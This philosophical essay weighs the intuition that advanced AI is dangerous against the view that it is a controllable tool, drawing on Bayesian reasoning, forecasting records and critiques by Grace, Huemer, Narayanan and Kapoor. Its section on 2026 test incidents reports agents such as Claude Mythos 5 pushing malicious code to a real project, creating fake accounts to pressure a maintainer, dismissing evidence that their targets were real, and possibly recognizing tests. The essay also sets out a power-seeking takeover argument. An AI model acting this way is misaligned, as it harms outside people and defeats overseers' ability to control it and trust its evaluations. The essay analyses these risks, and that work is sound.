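**Familiar examples.** Millions of people know about HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*. That doesn't show that the films caused anyone's fear. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which a short video presenting language models as companions made people attribute more of a mind to them, so what people watch can affect how they see AI. Films would also frighten people whether or not AI was dangerous. But they don't predict the danger intuition very well, because Skynet turns on humanity as an enemy, while Hinton fears a system that merely finds people in the way of its goal. (HAL is closer to what he has in mind.)

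Past software, such as spreadsheets, has a better claim to be evidence than fictional AI such as Skynet, because it is real. Experience with software does seem to affect people's judgments. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment, the students who had used AI least blamed it much more than those who had used it most. The experienced students may have learned something true about today's chatbots, or may just have got used to them. Either way, their experience would have been the same whatever future agents turn out to be like.

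In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, Huemer argues that the usual extinction scenarios depend on AI having desires in the sense that people do. If so, people may be projecting human rivalry onto a machine, which they could easily do even if it wanted nothing. But he concedes that an AI modelled on the average human mind might treat us as people have treated weaker tribes and other species. Companies train language models on human writing, so some of the projection may be accurate. A reader's comment under the essay also mentions the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. That argument doesn't depend on rivalry, so explaining the intuition as projection doesn't answer it.

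The assumption that tomorrow will be like today has influenced some people's forecasts. The sceptics in the eight-week debate gave the slow pace of change as a reason for their low estimates. The assumption would also make people feel safe even if they were about to lose control of AI, because everything might look normal until they did. But using this to debunk the tool intuition runs into the emerald problem again, because most things do go on as before, and a person who gave up the assumption altogether couldn't predict anything. The debunker also has to show that highly capable agents will differ from earlier software in ways that affect control.

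Huemer infers a "strong, widespread bias" towards disaster predictions from humanity's long record of false alarms, but most of his examples are not alarms. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Computers have since done both. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These predictions show that researchers expected progress too soon, not that they enjoyed predicting disasters. Counting only false alarms also can't measure a bias, because people sometimes fail to predict disasters that do happen, such as the financial crisis of 2008.

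The evidence that people flinch from alarming conclusions is even weaker. It is one person's impression of a few friends, given in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The commenter writes that after long conversations about AI, the friends agreed that it might be dangerous but felt that it would never affect them personally.

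Either feeling could arise whether or not AI is dangerous. But they lead people to opposite conclusions, so neither explains much until someone can say when people welcome bad news and when they avoid it. Perhaps people enjoy predictions of doom until they would have to act on them, but someone would have to test that on subjects other than AI.

People who already find AI frightening are more likely to spend years looking for reasons to fear it. If a hundred people look for arguments on one side and only five on the other, the larger side will probably find more good arguments even if it is wrong. The LessWrong post adds that people who warn about AI can gain status and donations, and that they mostly do it online, where bad news attracts attention. All this could happen even if AI were harmless, which is a reason to ask how hard each side has looked, but it can't show that a particular argument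 fails.

Companies that sell AI have a much larger financial interest in the outcome, and some of their leaders have publicly attacked the pessimists. But most people who think of software as a tool don't own an AI company, and it isn't obvious which belief is better for business. The LessWrong post mentions researcher Timnit Gebru's theory that fear of an AI catastrophe benefits the companies by encouraging investors to help them keep ahead of competitors. Huemer's ethics article points out that courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury without proving they would be biased. That is a good rule for choosing jurors, but a defendant's brother can still give him a sound alibi, and the court has to check it.

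### What "that's ridiculous" gets right

Many people reject the idea of an AI catastrophe because it sounds absurd. The LessWrong post defends this reaction, which looks like one we should explain away, by looking for the evidence behind it. Its sceptic, Bob, has noticed that human consumption has been rising for about 12,000 years, through wars and plagues, and human extinction would end that trend. He also knows that clever theories often fail in ways their inventors didn't expect, and he has noticed that the idea of an AI catastrophe comes from science fiction.

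Some invented numbers help explain the point about science fiction. Suppose that 10 percent of ideas are true, whether or not they appear in stories. Bob hears 1,000 ideas from science fiction because the stories are fun. Another 1,000 ideas never appear in stories. People pass on all 100 of the true ones but only 100 of the 900 false ones, because a false idea without a story is usually too dull to repeat.

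| Ideas Bob hears | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| From science fiction | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| From elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 50% |

So Bob is right to be more suspicious of an idea from science fiction than of the other ideas he hears. The idea is no less likely to be true than one picked at random, but it reached him without the usual filter. If scientists who would normally discard eight of every nine false ideas examine it and keep it, its chance of being true goes back up to 50 percent, provided they weren't influenced by the same science fiction.

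The long trend is weaker evidence than it seems. The post concedes that the curve it fits to past growth makes no predictions from 2047 onwards, and a commenter adds that the formula gives imaginary numbers for world output after that. Someone who trusts the curve should therefore expect something unprecedented. Another commenter points out that nobody has a record of past apocalypses to learn from, since a civilization can have at most one. The trend would therefore look unbroken to anyone still there to examine it.

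Bob's doubts about clever theories hold up better. In the comments, the post's writer estimates that the risk of catastrophe would be about 99 percent on Yudkowsky's model of AI, but lowers this to about 60 percent to allow for the ways theories go wrong: a 20 percent chance that the model is right, and a 40 percent chance that it is wrong but a catastrophe happens for some other reason. That is a large drop, but the risk is still far above the 1 percent line.

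Several commenters think that reactions like Bob's are useful for deciding whether to look into a subject, but that a person who has examined the arguments should rely mostly on the arguments. Similarly, someone buying a used car might start with the dealer's reputation and then look under the bonnet. But a buyer who can't tell a good engine from a bad one should keep taking the reputation into account, and most people are in that position with long theoretical arguments about AI.

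The danger intuition may contain evidence of the same kind. People have often been outwitted by someone cleverer, and may remember the lesson but not the occasions. So anyone who traces either intuition to a feeling still has to ask where the feeling came from.

### What an asymmetry would look like

If each side fully explains away the other's intuition, both likelihood ratios fall to 1, and an undecided person returns to their original odds. Partial debunking may not help either, because two intuitions that were equally strong evidence still cancel out if each loses half its weight. All eight explanations are currently plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of them contributes. The tie would break only if one intuition turned out to depend on irrelevant causes much more than the other does.

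Researchers could test whether a cause explains an intuition by comparing people it has affected with similar people it hasn't. Suppose that 60 percent of people who have seen many films about hostile AI have the danger intuition, and so do 56 percent of otherwise similar people who have seen none. Films would then explain very little of the intuition. Suppose also that 80 percent of AI company employees have the tool intuition, compared with 35 percent of equally knowledgeable people who have no money at stake. That would be a reason to distrust the tool intuition, at least among the employees.

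Finding that AI company employees worry less about AI than other people do wouldn't prove that their stake influences them, because people who think AI is safe may be more willing to work for an AI company. A better study would question the same people before and after they gained or lost a stake. If employees became much more worried within months of selling their shares, and had learned nothing new about AI, the shares had probably been influencing them. The study should also question people before and after they leave organizations that campaign about AI risk, to see whether they become less worried.

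Even a clear result would be a reason to distrust only the people whom the cause had affected. If shareholders turned out to feel safe because of their shares, that would be no reason to distrust Huemer, who has no obvious financial stake in AI. Explaining away his intuition would need a different cause, perhaps his habit of picturing AI as a person doing calculations in a room.

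## Which intuition has the better explanation and evidence behind it?

A naval architect who is sure that a steel ship will float can explain why. A hull sinks only until it has pushed aside its own weight in water, and a ship's hull encloses so much air that this happens well before water reaches the deck. From this she can calculate how low the ship will sit with a given cargo, and anyone can check her answer at the dock. A passenger who feels that so much steel ought to sink can't offer anything similar. The architect's intuition has *explanatory backing*: a tested account of why the claim would be true. Stories about killer-robot films and company profits explain only why people believe a claim.

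### When a theory may overrule an intuition

Kelly treated Gettier's stories about lucky true beliefs as a model of how philosophers should drop a principle. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, suspects that philosophers dropped this one too quickly. He notes that philosophers who study knowledge will abandon a theory over one awkward case, while hardly anyone in ethics thinks one such case refutes utilitarianism.

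People used to count whales as fish, and a whale would have seemed to them to be a fish. They could have corrected this just by learning that living in water wasn't the most important thing most fish had in common, without learning anything new about whales. Another of Weatherson's examples is Gilbert Ryle's intuition that scratching your head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained that people rarely bother to call an action voluntary unless something seems wrong with it, so the word sounds odd here even though it is accurate.

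Weatherson judges a theory by four things:

- how many intuitions it contradicts, and how strong they are
- whether it has unacceptable consequences elsewhere
- whether it groups things in a way that matters to other theories, as the modern meaning of "fish" does
- how simple it is

Simplicity alone is not enough. "Everyone who exists knows every truth" is a very simple theory of knowledge, but it contradicts almost every intuition on the subject. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief contradicts far fewer, and Weatherson thinks it may do better than its rivals on the other three tests. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines his defence but concludes that the theory is false. Even if it is, the whale example is enough to support his general point.

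He also mentions that philosophers sometimes call fantastic cases "spoils to the victor", meaning that whichever theory does best on ordinary cases should be used to settle the strange ones. Agents much more capable than people are a strange case. If one theory clearly explained how existing AI behaves, people should trust it over their gut feelings about future AI, but a theory first has to do better than its rivals on existing AI.

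### Fitting a curve to noisy data

Beckstead (2013), in a dissertation on the importance of the far future, treats intuitions as measurements that contain errors. A scientist who plots noisy measurements can always draw a wiggly curve through every point, but it will usually predict the next point worse than a straight line that misses a few, because the wiggles follow the errors. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. The scientist shouldn't ignore the points either, so she has to weigh how well each curve fits them against how plausible it was before she saw the data. The more error she expects, the more she should rely on prior plausibility.

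Suppose a simple theory agrees with 18 out of 20 yes-or-no judgments, and a complicated theory, patched to fit them, agrees with all 20. Suppose also that before looking at the judgments, a philosopher thinks the simple theory is 100 times as likely as the complicated one.

- If each judgment has an 80 percent chance of being right, each of the two misses favours the complicated theory by 4 to 1, or 16 to 1 together. The simple theory is still about 6 times as likely.
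- If each judgment has a 95 percent chance of being right, each miss favours the complicated theory by 19 to 1, or 361 to 1 together. The complicated theory is now about 3.6 times as likely.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and Beckstead warns that they often aren't. If a compass is equally likely to be off in either direction, you can find north by averaging many readings. But suppose someone reads that compass once and sets a second compass to point mostly in that direction. More readings from the second compass won't get you closer to north. Asking a thousand people about AI has the same problem if they all got their idea of software from spreadsheets, or their idea of superintelligence from one book.

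Beckstead writes about moral intuitions. The two intuitions about AI have an extra problem because they concern conditions nobody has measured. Two curves can fit all the existing data equally well and then diverge beyond it. An elastic band stretches further with each weight you hang from it until it snaps, and you can't predict when it will snap from measurements with light weights unless you also know something about rubber. Similarly, a record of software staying under control is less useful than an explanation of *why* it did, because we might be able to use the explanation to judge whether the reason will still apply.

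### Strange results that turned out to be right

A good theory can also make a strange conclusion acceptable. In the two derivations by Gowers described earlier, mathematicians reject a rational square root of 2 but accept *i*, a square root of −1. Gowers ends both passages, which *One Man's Modus Ponens* reprints, by saying that such remarkable numbers deserve further study. The remark is a joke when it refers to an integer that is both even and odd, but mathematicians were right to study *i* further.

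In 1572 the Italian mathematician Rafael Bombelli showed what such numbers could do. The standard formula for solving x³ = 15x + 4 gives:

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

This looks meaningless, but √−121 is 11*i* and (2 + *i*)³ = 2 + 11*i*, so the two cube roots are 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*, which add up to 4. Someone who thinks *i* is nonsense can still check that 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4.

In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton showed that *i* was logically safe as well as useful. He treated complex numbers as pairs of real numbers and multiplied them by the rule (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc). Under this rule, (0, 1) times itself is (−1, 0), which represents −1, so (0, 1) represents *i*. Any contradiction in the complex numbers would therefore also be a contradiction in the real numbers, which everyone already accepted.

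Physics has a similar case. Quantum mechanics describes pairs of particles whose measurements are correlated however far apart they are. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that if this description were complete, a measurement on one particle would determine what was real about the other, distant particle. They thought no reasonable idea of reality could allow this, so they concluded that quantum mechanics was incomplete and that the particles had always had definite properties that the theory left out.

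John Bell found a way to test this in 1964, and a later version of his test is easy to follow. An experimenter makes one of two measurements, A₁ or A₂, on one particle, and one of two measurements, B₁ or B₂, on the other. Every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry all four answers with them, and the choice of measurement on one side can't affect the other side, then for each pair of particles:

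A₁ × (B₁ + B₂) + A₂ × (B₁ − B₂) = 2 or −2

This holds because one of the brackets is always 0 and the other is always 2 or −2. The average over many pairs therefore can't be more than 2, but quantum mechanics allows it to reach about 2.83. In 1982 Alain Aspect's team in France measured about 2.7.

In an interview quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg says that Einstein's objection ended up vindicating quantum mechanics. That is slightly too strong, because the experiments don't prove the theory complete. Some rival theories still give particles hidden properties, but they let a measurement of one particle affect another far away, which is what Einstein found unreasonable.

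Many conclusions that sound absurd are false, but we can't tell which ones by how absurd they sound. Bombelli and Bell each found a consequence that doubters could check. So the two sides of the AI dispute need to say how their claims would come true, and what we should expect to see along the way.

### How people could lose control

The danger side's explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI systems to achieve results, because a system that can pursue a goal by itself is worth more than one that needs instructions at every step.
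2. Training is imprecise, so some systems end up with goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal, and so does not being switched off. A system with an unintended goal therefore has a reason to gain power and avoid correction.
4. Agents much more capable than people are good enough at this to succeed.
5. Once they have succeeded, people can't take control back.

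In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts sets out a similar argument and then looks for holes in it. For each hole, she describes what the world would look like if that hole mattered, which makes her objections easy to compare with what has happened since.

One objection is that systems can pursue goals to different degrees. A thermostat barely pursues one, while a perfect maximizer told to keep a room at 68 degrees might buy a research laboratory and build a mining empire to make sure. Most useful systems could fall well short of that maximizer. An AI that runs Walmart might act like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, without searching for strange new ways to do it. Grace thinks companies would often prefer this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. If she is right, the third step is much weaker than it looks, because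 a system can be very useful without taking every chance to gain power.

Grace also doubts that slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does. AI that learns human values from enough examples might also get them nearly right. She admits that this argument fails if a system understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal until nobody can stop it.

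Gaining power also takes effort. Grace wants romance in her life, and ruling the universe would probably help a little, but it would take far too much effort to be a sensible way to get a date. Taking over would presumably be easier for a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much easier.

Power also doesn't come mainly from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would still need what people get from society, including information, money, rights and allies. This makes a sudden takeover by one machine less likely. It is less reassuring about a large number of AIs, which Grace guesses would be better than people at absorbing knowledge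 and working together.

Finally, Grace restates the whole argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, seek power, can do things no individual can, and have goals that don't quite match humanity's. People complain about them but don't usually expect them to end the world. The obvious objection is that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, and are not much smarter than people. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then rely on those differences openly. The version above does so in its fourth step, so it depends heavily on how much more capable the agents are.

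Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone could think disaster is overwhelmingly likely. Her objections work well against Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 percent, but they give much weaker support to the tool claim, which holds only if the risk is below 1 percent.

At least one of the gaps she pointed out has mostly closed. In one of the safe futures she described, most of the demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Developers have since put enormous effort into building agents, and customers use them.

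### How people could keep control

The tool side can also explain why its claim would be true:

1. Developers decide what to build, what it can access and when to release it.
2. They release it gradually, so faults appear while the damage is still small.
3. They correct those faults, partly because customers don't want unreliable products.
4. By the time agents are much more capable than people, developers have had years of practice at controlling them, and people still hold most of the power.

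This is how aircraft, lifts and electricity became safe, so it has a better record than any theory about superintelligence. But that record comes from machines that don't behave differently when people test them.

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, Huemer explains why he doubts that a machine would carry out a complicated plan for extinction by mistake. Developers train a model by adjusting its numbers until it makes few errors, and he thinks it very unlikely that the resulting numbers would happen to produce such a specific series of actions. The self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg only failed to brake, and didn't swerve to follow her as she moved out of the way.

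This is a good argument against extinction by random malfunction. But a rare sequence of actions is hard to find only if nothing is searching for it. Very few sequences of moves beat a strong chess player, yet chess programs regularly find them without having any desires. The danger side argues that training makes systems better at finding the rare sequences of actions that achieve a goal, and that some of those sequences involve evading human control. Nobody trains AI to exterminate humanity, as Huemer could reply, but the danger side claims only that controlling people would be useful for other goals. The danger claim also doesn't require extinction, and there are many more ways for people to lose control of AI than to die out.

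Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger case for the tool side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because it doesn't depend on whether AI has desires. They separate what a system can do from the power people give it. Companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, and an AI would have to work reliably in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. An AI that took its instructions far too literally would fail long before then. People also have many ways to control a system whose goals they don't fully trust, such as monitoring it, limiting its access and building in automatic shut-offs.

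Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, but they see it as a transformative general-purpose technology, like electricity. They think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change, and they want society to invest in resilience. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems, but also time to become dependent on AI. Someone could agree with all of this and still put the chance of permanently losing control above 1 percent.

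Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways for humanity to survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. The tool and danger claims both suppose that developers do build highly capable agents, so the tool claim depends on the last two, good goals and good oversight. If these are equally reliable and fail independently, each has to work more than 90 percent of the time to keep the chance that both fail below 1 percent. If the same rush to beat competitors weakens both, they need to be more reliable than that.

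Cappelen and colleagues see problems with each. People and AI may compete for scarce resources, and people's plans to control AI are also a source of conflict. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it. These objections rest on argument rather than measurement, as does most of the case for expecting 90 percent.

### What forecasters got wrong

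People who understand AI better might be expected to predict it better. The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
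|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect rapid progress in language models. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by only about 2 or 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

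Both groups of forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air also captured far less than either group expected. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. That seems to support the sceptics' preference for expecting the future to resemble the present. But the two rules produce very different forecasts for AI, since continuing the trend in its abilities leads to extremely capable systems.

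The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. So neither side can yet say that the forecasters with the better record agree with it, although the next set of questions, due in 2030, may change that.

The surprising results have only limited bearing on the dispute. They make it more likely that developers will build highly capable agents, but that is a premise of both the tool claim and the danger claim. They are weak evidence against the idea that people will have plenty of time to practise, because even skilled forecasters who were thinking hard about AI did not predict its progress.

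### Chess without a knight

Huemer also argues that people would win a conflict with a hostile superintelligence because they would start with huge advantages. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was probably much cleverer than his guards, but he never got out of prison. The world's best chess program would beat Magnus Carlsen, but Huemer says Carlsen would win every time if the program started without one of its knights. He says that giving the program a trillion times more processing power or ten more years of training would make no difference.

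In 2020 this looked about right. The grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, then one of the strongest programs, 5–1 in a match where it started each game a knight down. But the developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, later trained a version to play without a knight, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games online. Fast games suit the program because people make more mistakes when they are short of time. These results don't show that it would beat Carlsen, who would presumably do much better in a slow game, but they do show that training matters a great deal, which Huemer denied.

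A perfect player would almost certainly beat any program that was missing a knight, but grandmasters aren't perfect. An ordinary chess program chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that a perfect player would avoid. A program trained for handicap games can keep the position complicated until its human opponent makes a mistake, so it may win even without the knight.

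Huemer is still right that a large enough head start beats any amount of skill. Nobody could lose to a chess program that had only its king. But a chess player keeps the extra knight unless he blunders, whereas people deliberately give away their advantages over AI. An AI agent without access to anything isn't much use, so companies give agents accounts, internet access and permission to run programs.

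### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents access to the real internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

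The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs.

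AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An AISI post from September adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

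Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blames the models' tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and their willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models, but it considers these cases more serious.

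The tool side can fairly point out that people caught these agents and that the AISI attacks failed. Turning off safeguards and leaving the internet on made misbehaviour more likely than it would be in an ordinary product, and AISI has since tightened its security, as engineers are supposed to do after a failure. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as its four. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of those transcripts came from agents that had no opportunity to do anything similar. A better measure would be how often agents misbehave when they have both a reason and an opportunity. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 did so in about a fifth of its runs.

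The danger side can fairly say that these failures look more like planning than like a car that fails to brake. Mythos 5 took a series of coherent steps, involving people outside the test, to reach a goal its testers had given it. The early steps of the danger account predict roughly this behavior, and Huemer thought real computer failures didn't look like it. But the goal was ordinary, and the model went too far in pursuing it. Nothing suggests that it hated anyone or wanted power for its own sake.

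The incidents are much weaker evidence for the last two steps, in which agents succeed and people can't take back control. Nothing in AISI's account of July suggests that the agents copied themselves or kept running after people tried to stop them, the kind of ability that the forecasters in the eight-week debate chose as their main crux. So the incidents weaken Huemer's version of the tool account more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which expects systems to misbehave and relies on people to contain them.

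Containing them depends on tests that show how a system will behave in use. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when the researchers repeated the scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have made the models safer, which would mean developers are correcting faults as the tool side expects. Or the newer models may be better at recognizing tests. If so, each generation could look safer than the last without being any safer, and developers would learn less and less from gradual release about the agents they most need to understand.

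## What if the tie-breakers disagree or leave a tie?

Suppose both sides agree to trust the intuition with the better tested explanation, and that turns out to be the intuition that AI is dangerous. Someone who is sure that software stays under control can still argue that if this tie-breaker works, AI is dangerous, but AI isn't dangerous, so the tie-breaker doesn't work. This is modus tollens again, and it is still valid. They could reject a further tie-breaker for choosing between tie-breakers in the same way.

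### Sorting apples

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Roderick Chisholm (1982) explains the difficulty with Descartes's image of sorting a pile of apples. You can recognize a bad apple by its look, feel and taste, but sorting beliefs is harder. You need a method for telling true beliefs from false ones, and to check that the method works, you must already know which beliefs are true.

Chisholm describes three responses to this circle:

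- *Methodists* start with a method and use it to judge beliefs. John Locke, for example, accepted only beliefs that came from the senses.
- *Particularists* start with beliefs they are sure of, such as that this is a hand, and judge methods by whether they get those beliefs right.
- *Sceptics* think that neither of the others can get started, so nobody can tell what they know.

Chisholm was a particularist who thought the methodist's starting rule was arbitrary. He quoted Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote that a sensible traveller may take a wrong road without suspecting it, but needs no great judgment to see the mistake when the road ends in a coal pit. David Hume had followed Locke's rule until he doubted that anyone could know whether physical objects exist, and Reid thought this result showed that the rule was wrong. But Chisholm admitted that he was assuming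 what the methodist and the sceptic deny. He thought that anyone, including the sceptic, can deal with the problem "only by begging the question".

Reid's traveller, who learns he has taken the wrong road when it ends in a coal pit, shows that it can be reasonable to reject a method because of where it leads. The rule of keeping whichever claim seems more plausible failed this way when it gave the wrong answer about even numbers. But everyone can see a coal pit, and mathematicians agree about even numbers, while the two sides of the AI dispute disagree about whether the conclusion a method leads to is wrong.

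Starting from methods isn't automatically more neutral, either. Pickavance, who argued that sceptics can have Moorean facts too, sees no real difference between particularists and methodists, because anyone can turn a claim into a method. "I know I have hands" becomes "reject any argument that I don't know I have hands." "Software stays under control" becomes "distrust any argument that software will escape," which only repeats the tool intuition. One way to catch this is to check whether the method also applies to disputes that have nothing to do with AI. "Trust the better tested explanation" applies to ships, whales and light, but "distrust any argument that software will escape" doesn't.

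The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes several attempts to avoid choosing a starting point. Earl Conee, for instance, begins with whatever seems true, both about particular cases and about methods, and adjusts all of it until it fits together. Most people probably do this already. But this approach lets someone use a method to show that the same method is good, and philosophers disagree about whether this is harmless. It also won't lead two people to agree if they start with very different ideas of what seems true.

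### Testing tie-breakers on old disputes

A more practical approach is to see how well each tie-breaker has worked before. Nicholas Rescher proposed something similar for methods in general, which was to apply a method and check whether it achieves its goal. For the AI dispute, researchers could collect disputes that everyone now regards as settled and count how often each tie-breaker would have favoured the right side.

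Suppose they find 40 disputes in which one intuition survived rewording and its rival didn't. If the survivor was right in 24 and wrong in 16, surviving counts in its favour by 24 to 16, a factor of 1.5. (Forty is not many. Even a useless tie-breaker would do at least this well about 13 percent of the time.)

Chisholm would object that this is still circular, because we can say that a method works only if we already know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* considers attempts to justify a source of belief by relying on that same source, and finds no fully satisfactory solution. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to answer a sceptic who doubts everything, but Hinton and Huemer aren't sceptics of that kind. They presumably agree that the Earth moves and that switching doors wins more often in the Monty Hall problem, so they already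 share many judgments about what is true and false that they can use to test a method.

A more ordinary weakness of the method is that settled disputes aren't typical. Many ended because somebody ran an experiment or found a proof, which is partly why a tie-breaker that favours tested explanations will have an excellent record. It may do less well on questions that nobody can test yet. The result also depends on which disputes are chosen. The tool side might pick old panics about new technology, while the danger side might pick engineers' assurances before accidents.

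So the two sides should choose the disputes before scoring them, and the tie-breakers before applying them to AI. Football leagues decide before the season how to separate teams that finish level on points, because by the last day every club would prefer the rule that helps it.

The philosopher Michael Lynch designed the *method game*, a thought experiment for choosing methods fairly. Players choose the methods that a society should rely on in public life, and must then live by them. Lagewaard (2021), in *Agnostic Response to Deep Disagreement*, compares the game to Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it. *Choosing Epistemic Methods* (2013) explains that the methods must be repeatable, adaptable to new problems, open to public judgment and usable by ordinary people. Players may rely on whatever methods they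 already have, but they choose for practical reasons. They don't have to prove that a method leads to the truth, so the game avoids Chisholm's circle.

People who argue about AI already know, or can guess, which tie-breakers favour them, so they can't really choose from behind a veil of ignorance. But they could let outsiders choose, or apply the chosen tie-breakers only to evidence gathered afterwards. The losing side could still reject the result, perhaps with good reason. It would have to point to something other than its loss to explain why a method it had accepted, and which had worked on the old disputes, failed on this one.

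### Combining the results

Several tie-breakers may point in different directions. If each has a likelihood ratio, we can combine them by multiplying, as we did with the two intuitions. Suppose the danger claim and the tool claim start at even odds, and take some invented results:

- In tests, agents go beyond their tasks, as the danger side's explanation predicts. This favours the danger claim by a factor of 2.
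- The danger intuition shifts more than the tool intuition when the wording changes. This favours the tool claim by a factor of 1.5.
- Well-informed newcomers move towards the danger intuition, which favours the danger claim by a factor of 1.2.

odds of danger to tool = 1 × 2 ÷ 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.6 to 1

That makes the danger claim 62 percent likely. But multiplying assumes that each result adds new evidence. If the newcomers moved only because they had heard about the same tests, their reaction adds no evidence beyond the tests, so we should drop the factor of 1.2. The odds then fall to 1.33 to 1, and the probability of the danger claim to 57 percent. If the newcomers also had some good reasons of their own, the probability is somewhere between the two.

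An alternative is to rank the tie-breakers and let the highest one decide unless it finds no difference at all. This is simpler, but it ignores evidence from the others. If the top tie-breaker favours the danger claim by a factor of only 1.1, and the others together favour the tool claim by a factor of 5, you would pick the danger claim even though its probability is only 18 percent. Ranking gives the right answer every time only if the top tie-breaker always outweighs all the others combined. No tie-breaker for the AI dispute is nearly as good as a ruler, which outweighs any number of people who think one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion looks longer.

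The ranking's one advantage is that it is harder to fudge. With numbers, someone who dislikes the answer of 62 percent can quietly change a 2 to a 1.3. This is another reason to set the numbers, or at least a range for each, before seeing the results.

### When the odds stay close to even

Factors this small may leave an undecided person almost as undecided as before. Two people who disagree may also find that neither has the better claim to be right. Philosophers disagree about what the two people should do in that case.

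One option is to **move towards the other side**. Christensen defends this, as his restaurant bill example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement supports it with an analogy. If your thermometer reads 72 degrees and my equally reliable one reads 75, it would be silly for you to trust yours just because you are holding it. Kelly's objection that opinions can swamp the evidence is strongest when both people have misread the evidence. If it supports a 30 percent probability but they say 70 and 90, it is hard to see why 80 should become the reasonable answer.

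It also isn't obvious where halfway is. The eight-week debate ended with median estimates of 0.12 percent for the sceptics and 20 percent for the concerned participants. The average is about 10 percent. But expressed as odds, the estimates are 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, and the point that differs from each by the same factor is about 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent, which is about a sixth of the average.

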